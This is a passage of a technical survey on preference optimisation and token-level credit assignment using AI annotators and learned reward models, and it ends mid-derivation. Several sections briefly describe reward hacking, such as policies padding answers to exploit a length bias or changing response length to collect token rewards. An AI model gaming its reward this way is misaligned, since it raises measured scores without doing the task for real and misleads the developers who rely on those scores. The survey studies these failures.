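# Reliability of AI-annotated and learned credit-assignment rewards in preference optimisation for language models

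## Preference optimisation and credit assignment

Preference optimisation trains language models on comparisons. A person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the language model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers, partly because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

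A preference comparison covers whole responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens or solution steps account for a response's score. Developers increasingly use other models for this, although those models make mistakes.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference optimisation trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

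The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance.

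A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. The trained model gives a sequence-level reward, which is one score for a whole response.

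Preference pairs determine only differences in reward, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, but Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. A label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response. The PRISM annotator may have preferred the correct name, the advice to check, or the fuller answer.

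### PPO and the KL penalty

In the next stage developers train the language model itself, which is now the policy $\pi_\theta$, to earn high rewards:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this objective $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy moves towards text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is a form of regularisation, an added term or constraint that guides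 training without being its main objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The standard algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A token's advantage estimates how much better the outcome was than expected at that point in the text. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected outcome. To keep each update small, PPO computes the ratio between a token's new and old probability and clips it to the range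 $[1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon]$, which removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond that range.

Developers usually apply the KL penalty at every token but add the reward model's score only at the last one. The value model must therefore learn which parts of the response raised or lowered the score. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, scoring only the last token can make it hard to train a value model that is accurate at each token, and the value model is typically about as large as the policy.

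Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the same report introduced, drops the value model. It samples several responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When each response has a single score, all of its tokens receive the same advantage.

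### DPO and its per-token form

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

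$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it cancels, because it is the same for both responses in a preference pair and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The resulting preference probability depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so developers can train the policy on preference pairs as if it were a classifier.

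The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Written out in full, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}\right)\right]$$

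where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Each term in the sums is the log-ratio reward of one token. It is positive if training has made the token likelier in its context and negative if training has made it less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability has doubled has a log-ratio reward of about 0.07.

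DPO assigns a reward to every token without token-level labels. It is harder to tell how reliable these rewards are, because the loss for a given pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' summed token rewards. Moving half a point of reward from one token to another in the same response leaves the loss unchanged. Overlaps among many pairs narrow the possible token rewards, but no term in the loss depends on a single token's reward alone.

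Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave a theoretical reason for some optimism. They derived DPO again with each token as a separate decision and showed that, for the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token and $V^*$ is the total reward, net of the KL penalty, that the best policy could still expect from a given position. A token's log-ratio reward is then its own reward plus the change in value it causes, which is a sensible notion of credit. However, the equation describes an ideal policy. When a policy is trained on real pairs, how close its learned values come to the true ones depends on the data.

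The same paper illustrated the point with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The researchers changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management, then computed the log-ratio rewards under a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The rewards identified the two false statements and changed little elsewhere. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave three counterexamples. In one of them, DPO gave a positive reward to an answer entirely in capitals although the prompt allowed only an initial capital. Both papers offer a few chosen examples, which cannot establish an error rate.

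### One score for many words

Suppose a user asks for the three most common gases in the atmosphere and the model replies "nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide". The third should be argon. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses an answer with this mistake to show what a single score leaves out. If the response gets a low score, GRPO lowers the probability of "nitrogen" and "oxygen" along with that of "carbon dioxide".

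Training can still succeed, because over many samples the correct gases also appear in answers that score well, while the wrong one mostly appears in answers that score badly. The unfair penalties partly average out, but this takes more data. DPO does better in the special case where the two responses in a pair are identical up to the wrong word, because their log-ratio terms up to that point are equal and cancel. But the two responses are usually separate attempts that differ in wording, length and content from the first line.

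Judging whether a token-level reward is wrong requires a precise definition of credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats a token's credit as the expected final reward when the text continues from that token, minus the expected final reward when it continues from a substitute in the same place. Replacing "carbon dioxide" with "argon" should raise the score, while replacing "nitrogen" with "helium" should lower it, so "nitrogen" deserves positive credit even though the response as a whole deserves a poor score. Credit therefore depends on the choice of substitute and on how the text continues. For this reason, Zhang regards scores from AI judges and similar models as stand-ins for credit until someone has checked them against such continuations.

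Credit assignment becomes harder as responses get longer. Zhang calls GRPO's equal sharing of credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. A solution to a grade-school mathematics problem takes around 500 tokens, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models that use tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more.

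An experiment by Wu and colleagues on toxic text suggests that finer-grained rewards can help. They trained GPT-2 large using a toxicity classifier to score either the whole output or the change in toxicity after each sentence. They then sampled four outputs per test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 before this training, 0.130 after training on whole-output scores and 0.081 after training on sentence scores. The same classifier supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the result is better evidence about efficient learning than about how toxic a human reader would find the text.

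### Why people rarely label tokens

Human labels for parts of a response do exist. For a question-answering task with reference answers of about 65 words, Wu and colleagues paid workers to mark the exact stretch of text containing each error, which took about six minutes per question. As a crude extrapolation, a 23,000-token solution would take one person more than 24 hours of continuous work at that pace. Labels that need a lawyer or a doctor cost even more.

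Agreement between annotators is another difficulty. When two workers marked the same 300 examples, they rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, so the researchers assigned their factual reward to whole sentences. People can locate errors, but they judge sentences more consistently than single tokens. Many tokens, such as "the" or half of a long word, have no obvious merit on their own.

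Developers therefore turned to AI annotators and credit-assignment models. An AI annotator is a language model that labels or scores responses or parts of them. A credit-assignment model is trained to divide a sequence-level reward among tokens or steps. Both can produce token-level rewards, which give each token a separate score, for far more text than people could read.

### Noise, bias and reward hacking

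Errors in these labels and rewards come in different kinds, and the differences matter for what a policy learns from them.

Random noise means label errors unrelated to the content of the responses, such as those of a rater who clicks the wrong button on one pair in twenty. The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for disagreement between raters when two responses are close in quality, but this rater also gets one in twenty of the obvious cases wrong.

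Systematic bias means label errors that correlate with a feature of the prompt or response, such as length or topic. For example, an AI annotator is biased if it keeps choosing the longer of two summaries even when the shorter one is better.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what developers wanted it to measure. For example, a policy may learn to pad its answers because the reward model favours length, even though readers find the longer answers no more useful. Hacking develops during training, when the policy learns to exploit a weakness in the reward, whereas noise and bias are properties of the labels.

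In the T-REG paper of December 2024, Zhou and colleagues warned that "AI-generated annotations and credit assignment models are prone to errors", which calls into question the reliability of the rewards and therefore the quality of the trained policy. Because of this concern, their method keeps preferences between whole responses as the main objective and uses token-level rewards only as regularisation. They did not measure how often such rewards are wrong, and they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards.

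A wrong reward can directly worsen the policy. If an AI annotator wrongly marks "carbon dioxide" as correct and an algorithm such as PPO trains on that mark, the update favours the error in that context. Mistakes can also affect neighbouring text. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. One wrong score on the tenth step therefore changes the advantage of every token in the first ten steps.

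## How AI annotators and credit-assignment models produce rewards

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI annotator replaces the human rater, and the rest of the training process stays the same. The annotator compares two whole responses, and developers train a reward model on its choices. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI model prefers it. The quality of the reward then depends on how closely the two probabilities match.

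Token-level rewards take more work to produce than whole-response rewards. Some developers have a language model edit a response or judge parts of it. Others train a model on whole-response labels alone and derive token rewards from its outputs or internal weights. These methods introduce errors at different points.

### AI labels for whole responses

RLAIF began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an assistant to avoid harm. They started with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, most of them written by a model. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from 16, and trained a fresh model to imitate the rewrites. They found that the criticisms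 were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the first answers.

Preference labels came next. The newly trained model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model then received the conversation, one of the principles, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two options and rescaled them to add up to one:

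$$p_A = \frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{A}) + P(\mathrm{B})}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, then $p_A = 0.75$. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. The reward model learns from soft labels by minimising

$$-\,p_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1 - p_A)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\big(p_A/(1-p_A)\big)$, which is about 1.1 for a label of 0.75. A soft label therefore sets both the direction and the size of the reward gap, so an overconfident annotator produces gaps that are too large.

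Bai and colleagues had this problem when they had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They got better results by limiting these labels to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.4. The limit makes a wrong label less harmful, but the label still favours the wrong response.

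The wording of the principles is another source of error. After too much training, some models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a similar procedure at Google and dealt with a bias towards the position of a response. Their annotator received two responses and a prompt ending in "Preferred Response=", and the researchers converted its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" into a soft label. The order of the responses affected the result, especially with smaller annotators. The researchers therefore ran each comparison in both orders and averaged:

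$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{"1"} \mid y_1, y_2) + P(\text{"2"} \mid y_2, y_1)\Big]$$

Suppose an annotator assigns a preference probability of 0.8 to whichever response comes first. Then $y_1$ gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5, or no preference. Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a bias that depends on the response itself. For example, an annotator that favours length will pick the longer response in both orders.

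These labels can still be good enough to train on. When people compared summaries from a policy trained on AI labels with summaries from one trained on human labels, they preferred each policy's summaries half of the time. The AI annotator was much larger than the policy trained on its labels.

The reward model adds errors of its own. Lee and colleagues point out that developers usually train it on responses from the initial policy, so it becomes less accurate as the policy's writing changes. In a variant that they call direct-RLAIF, the annotator scores each new response during training and no reward model is needed. It assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected score

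$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This removes the ageing reward model but trains the policy directly against the annotator's own biases. The expected score also hides uncertainty. An annotator that is certain of a 7 and one that is split evenly between 4 and 10 give the same reward.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and sampled answers to each from four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 gave each of the 255,864 answers separate ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can use the average of the four ratings as an answer's reward and form preference pairs by comparing averages.

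To reduce bias, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, had it rate the four answers to an instruction together so that it would apply one standard, and had it explain each rating. They also included strong and weak models from the same families in the pool, so that a family's writing style would not always be associated with good answers.

Averaging creates a different risk, because a high rating on one quality can make up for a low rating on another. In a hypothetical example, with ratings in the order given above, a fluent but partly false answer rated 5, 2, 5 and 5 averages 4.25, while a true but less useful answer rated 4, 5, 4 and 3 averages 4.0. The preference pair would favour the partly false answer even though every rating could be reasonable.

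### Token labels from edits and judgements

If a language model improves a poor response with as few changes as possible, the words it changed are probably the faulty ones. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a method called FIGA on this idea in *Beyond Imitation*.

The model Alpaca-7b first answered each query. A reward model scored its answer and a reference answer from an existing dataset, and the researchers kept only the queries where Alpaca's answer scored badly and the reference scored clearly higher. ChatGPT then chose the main fault in Alpaca's answer from a short list (missing detail, inaccuracy, poor structure or something else) and lightly corrected it, using the reference as a guide. This produced 17,333 pairs of original and revised answers.

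To find the changed tokens, the researchers used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. With $\hat{y}$ for the original answer and $\tilde{y}$ for the revised one, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_t \hat{r}_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

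The weight $\tilde{r}_t$ is 1 for tokens that ChatGPT added or substituted, and the weight $\hat{r}_t$ is 0.5 for tokens that it deleted or replaced. Each weight is 0 for all other tokens. Training on this loss makes the new tokens more likely and the discarded ones less likely.

In the answer about atmospheric gases, the ideal edit replaces "carbon dioxide" with "argon". If ChatGPT also changes "most common" to "most abundant", the loss penalises the harmless word "common" as heavily as each token of "carbon dioxide". The loss does not penalise mistakes that ChatGPT leaves unchanged. Such omissions may be frequent, since the revisions closed a little over half of the gap in average reward-model score between the original answers and the references. The averages were −1.07 for the original answers, 1.78 for the revisions and 3.94 for the references.

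Guo and colleagues used a negative label to penalise a discarded token only if the model had given that token a probability above about 55%, so that training would target confident mistakes. Without this filter, the average score across their tests fell from 34.9 to 28.1, below the model's score of 31.7 before training. Wrong labels may explain part of the drop, but training that pushes probabilities down is also known to be unstable.

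The researchers also had ChatGPT rate the effect of individual words directly. Using these ratings to choose which tokens to encourage gave an average score of at most 31.6, while the edit-based labels reached 34.2 in the comparable setting with no penalties. Asking for a better text and comparing the two versions worked better than asking which words mattered, at least with the 2023 version of ChatGPT and one small policy.

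FIGA needs a new edit for every response it learns from. *TLCR* (2024) describes a way to extend edit-based labels to text that no annotator has edited. GPT-4 received a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and made minimal changes to the rejected one. The researchers compared the versions by Levenshtein distance, as in FIGA, and labelled discarded tokens negative, new tokens positive and unchanged tokens neutral. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to predict these labels, with targets of 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. During PPO training each token's reward is

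$$r_t = 2\,D_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - 1$$

where $D_\phi$ is the discriminator's probability that the token is positive. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8, and a probability of 0.3 gives −0.4.

The discriminator picks up errors from GPT-4's unnecessary edits and adds its own. GPT-4 had the whole response and a better one for comparison, but the discriminator has only the prompt and the text up to the current token. The formula also bases the size of a reward on the discriminator's confidence, regardless of how much the error matters. If the discriminator is more confident that a spelling is wrong than that a medical claim is false, the spelling gets the larger penalty. In one example from the paper, the discriminator gave negative rewards to "samoosa", a variant spelling of "samosa", in an otherwise good answer.

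The paper also notes that the labels come from a fixed dataset, which the policy's writing may stop resembling, and that the discriminator is biased because it is unclear what people prefer. The discriminator's reported accuracy of 81.4% measures agreement with labels derived from GPT-4's edits, which may be wrong.

The TLCR paper also tested rewards of only one sign. Without negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which collected more positive rewards, and without positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses, which collected fewer negative ones. TLCR does not use a total score to limit the sum of its token rewards, so length alone can raise or lower that sum.

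RLMEC applies the editing idea mainly to reasoning. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) describes how a stronger teacher model helps train a generative reward model to rewrite wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. The reward model then supplies token-level rewards for reinforcement learning, and an added imitation term keeps training focused on the tokens that led to the error. The TLCR paper criticises RLMEC for an inadequate reward model that forces it to rely heavily on regularisation.

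Minimal edits can overcount the mistakes in a mathematical solution, because correcting one error also changes the later steps that depend on it. Suppose a solution states that 3 × 4 = 11 and then that 11 + 2 = 13. A corrected version must change both 11s to 12 and the 13 to 14. Comparing the texts marks three errors, although the solution contains only one mistake and the second line adds its numbers correctly.

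### Dividing one score among tokens

Credit-assignment models need only whole-response labels, which are cheaper than labels for single words.

Attention-based credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses weights that already exist inside the reward model. Most language models are transformers, networks that use attention weights to set how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at a given position. ABC takes the weights $a_t$ that the reward model places on the response's tokens when it computes the final score, and divides the score in proportion:

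$$r_t = a_t\, R(x,y), \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

The method adds little computation because the reward model computes these attention weights anyway. But a high weight shows only that the reward model drew on a token, not whether the token helped or hurt. The weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If the answer about gases scores −1 and "nitrogen" has an attention weight of 0.2, then "nitrogen" gets a reward of −0.2 even though it is correct. The *TLCR* paper objects that ABC therefore cannot clearly separate good contributions from bad ones.

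RED, short for reward redistribution, can give both signs. It runs the reward model on each prefix, meaning the response up to a given token, and pays each token the change in score that it causes:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

Adding up these differences cancels the intermediate scores, leaving the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one. The empty response's score depends only on the prompt.

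Reward models usually learn from finished responses, so a low score for a prefix such as "The three most common gases are" may reflect only the missing ending. Token rewards also depend on where the reward model's score changed, which can be later than the mistake. If a solution goes wrong on line two and the score drops only when the final answer appears, the tokens in the final answer receive the penalty.

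In Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), Zhong and colleagues train a model with DPO, freeze it, and use $\beta \log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each token as a reward for training a new policy with PPO. PPO uses each token's reward separately, although the DPO loss constrained only the difference in total reward between whole responses.

The following example compares the two calculations on one answer to the question about gases, "Nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide", treated as six tokens. All scores and probabilities are invented. The empty response scores 0, and $\beta = 0.1$.

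| Token | Reward model's score for the prefix | Prefix difference | Probability under reference policy | Probability under DPO model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| , | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.000 |
| oxygen | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| , | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.069 |
| carbon | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.069 |
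| dioxide | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.000 |
| Total | | −0.5 | | | −0.115 |

The two totals are on different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters. Prefix differences reward the two correct gases and put most of the penalty on "carbon". The token "dioxide" gets only a small penalty because the mistake was already clear by then.

Log-ratio rewards, by contrast, give the second comma the same penalty as "carbon". In this example the preferred training responses usually had "and" before the last item, so DPO made the comma less likely there. The log-ratio measures that change but does not distinguish style from fact. The token "oxygen" gets almost no reward because its probability was already 0.90, and even a rise to 1 would bring a reward of only 0.011. In general a log-ratio reward cannot exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so correct but predictable tokens always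 get small rewards, while penalties have no such limit.

SePO (Selective Preference Optimization), by Yang and colleagues, uses log-ratios only to choose tokens. It trains a model with DPO, uses it to score every token, and then trains the policy on only the highest-scoring tokens of preferred responses and the lowest-scoring tokens of rejected ones. If the answer above were a rejected response, keeping the lowest-scoring third of its tokens would select "carbon" and the second comma. Errors in the size of a reward matter less than in RTO, because selection depends on rank. But a key token that SePO doesn't select has no direct effect on training.

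In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace two faults of log-ratio rewards to their formula. A token's reward depends on the probability of generating it, and a flawed policy can give a mistake a high probability. Dividing by the reference policy's probability can also produce outliers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a rare token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 0.23, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 gets only 0.06. In a worked mathematics problem in the paper, log-ratios gave large rewards to line breaks but not to amounts such as "$7".

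Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), separates scoring from writing. It is a network that outputs a number $Z(s_t, a_t)$ for token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and nobody uses it to generate text. The researchers train it on preference pairs with

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} Z(s_t^w, a_t^w) - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t=1}^{T_l} Z(s_t^l, a_t^l)\right] - \gamma\right)$$

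The formula compares average scores, so a response gains nothing merely by being longer. The constant $\gamma$ sets a margin. With the paper's values of $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the preferred response's average must be at least 10 points higher for the formula to give it at least a 50% chance of winning.

In theory, $Z$ tracks a Q-function, the total reward expected after writing a given token and continuing in the best possible way. The derivation starts from the ideal policy, under which a token's log-probability is proportional to its Q-value minus the value of the text before it. To get a usable loss, Chen and colleagues assume that the ideal policy is almost certain of each next token. This approximation seems more plausible for arithmetic than for open-ended writing, where several words may be equally good. They also treat $\gamma$ as fixed, although in the derivation it varies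 with response lengths and the highest score available at each position.

As with DPO, the loss for a pair doesn't determine any single token's score, and using separate models for scoring and writing doesn't fix this. The researchers recommend a large and capable starting model because token-level rewards require finer distinctions. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct in most experiments.

On two sets of mathematics problems, policies trained by PPO with Q-RM solved an average of 52.6% at the first attempt, compared with 48.0% for policies trained with log-ratio rewards. This is good evidence that Q-RM gives a more useful training signal in mathematics, though the comparison doesn't test individual token rewards. For general instruction-following, the researchers trained Q-RM on 52,712 UltraFeedback pairs ranked by GPT-4. When GPT-4 ranked the wrong response higher, Q-RM learned the wrong preference.

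Researchers have also derived token rewards from a reward model's gradients. T-REG (Zhou et al.) derives them by comparing a model's token probabilities under two opposing prompts.

### Rewards for solution steps

In mathematics a computer can often check the final answer, which makes it possible to label steps without human or AI judgement. Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues developed for training process reward models, does this by sampling. It takes a solution up to a certain step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the $N$ continuations reach the correct answer. If $c$ of them do, there are two ways to label the step:

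$$\text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N}$$

The process reward model then learns to predict the labels from the text alone, so it can score new solutions without further sampling. Researchers call the use of random samples to estimate these labels Monte Carlo labelling.

Suppose someone buys four pens at $3 each, pays with a $20 note and wants to know the change. A solution begins "The pens cost $11 in total", which is wrong. Out of eight continuations, five subtract 11 from 20 and answer $9. The other three recalculate the cost as $12 and correctly answer $8. The hard label for the first step is 1, as if it were right. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375, which is lower but still gives the false statement partial credit.

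Correct steps can also get wrong labels. If the model finishes a hard problem correctly only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%, and a correct step then gets a label of 0 under both rules.

More samples make soft labels less noisy, but they can make hard labels worse. If 5% of continuations from a wrong step recover, the chance that at least one does, making the hard label 1, is about 34% with eight samples and about 96% with 64. With enough samples, almost any recoverable mistake will be labelled correct.

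Soft labels estimate how likely a particular model is to succeed from a certain point, not whether the last step was correct, and more samples cannot fix this. A stronger model recovers from more mistakes, so it gives wrong steps higher labels. For credit assignment, the change in the label between steps is more informative. If six of eight continuations succeed from before the step about the pens and three of eight succeed after it, the step has lowered the estimated chance of success by 37.5 percentage points.

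Restarting a solution from its text also adds some noise. Zhang notes that feeding a prefix back into a model does not exactly resume the computation that produced it. He recommends repeating nominally identical restarts to measure how much the results vary by chance. Developers can learn little from a difference between two steps that is smaller than this variation.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) avoids sampling from each step. It trains a reward model $\pi_\phi$ that is itself a language model, and gives each token the log-ratio reward $\beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A step's reward is the sum over its tokens, and $R_\phi$ is the sum over the whole solution. The formula is the same as RTO's, but the labels differ. PRIME doesn't need preference pairs, because an automatic check marks each whole solution as correct ($o = 1$) or incorrect ($o = 0$). The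 reward model then minimises

$$-\,o \log \sigma(R_\phi) - (1 - o)\log\big(1 - \sigma(R_\phi)\big)$$

Researchers call these process rewards implicit because training uses no step-level labels. PRIME also keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions during reinforcement learning. This addresses the ageing that Lee and colleagues described, because the reward model keeps training on the kind of text it has to score.

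However, the check covers only the final answer, so if two mistakes cancel out, the label raises the total reward of a faulty argument. The loss also depends only on this total, so a reward model could classify every solution correctly while crediting the wrong steps.

### The methods compared

The table's column on sums covers the rewards each method's formula produces, before PPO or a similar algorithm adds a KL penalty or rescales them.

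| Method | Source of signal | Training needed | Do token rewards sum to the sequence reward? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, RLAIF | AI model's probabilities for two responses | Reward model | No token rewards | Position or length bias; overconfident labels |
| Direct-RLAIF | AI model's expected score from 1 to 10 | None for the annotator | No token rewards | Policy exploits the annotator's biases |
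| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on four qualities | Reward model | No token rewards | High ratings offset a falsehood |
| FIGA | ChatGPT's edits | None beyond the policy, given an existing reward model | No | Penalises harmless wording; misses unedited mistakes |
| TLCR | GPT-4's edits | Discriminator | No | Confuses confidence with importance |
| RLMEC | Rewrites of wrong solutions | Generative reward model | No | Marks correct steps that follow from a mistake |
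| ABC | Reward model's attention weights | Reward model | Yes | Gives every token the same sign |
| RED | Change in score after each token | Reward model | Yes, minus the score of an empty response | Misjudges unfinished text; places blame too late |
| RTO | DPO log-ratios | DPO model | Yes, to the DPO model's own reward, up to a constant for each prompt | Penalises style; gives predictable tokens little credit |
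| SePO | Ranking of tokens by DPO log-ratio | DPO model | Only before selection | Drops important tokens |
| Q-RM | Token scores learned from preference pairs | Separate scoring network | No; their average is the sequence score | Places credit on the wrong token |
| Math-Shepherd | Share of continuations that reach the right answer | Process reward model | No; it scores steps | Accepts wrong steps that a model can recover from |
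| PRIME | Correctness of final answers | Reward model, updated during training | Yes, to its own reward | Credits faulty reasoning that ends correctly |

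## Theory of how reward errors change what a model learns

Some ways of dividing a score among tokens leave the best policy unchanged even when they credit the wrong words, while others change which response is best. What the model learns also depends on the score itself, which random label errors mostly weaken but systematic errors can reverse.

### What comparisons of whole responses leave open

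A four-token response can earn a total reward of 2 in many ways, such as token rewards of (0, 0, 0, 2), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) or (3, −1, 0, 0). Against a response that scores 0, each gives the same preference probability, $\sigma(2) \approx 88\%$. People's choices between the two responses therefore can't show which token rewards are correct, however many people compare them.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues described exactly how much remains open. They replaced the single score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a sum of token rewards, and treated two sets of token rewards as equivalent if

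$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

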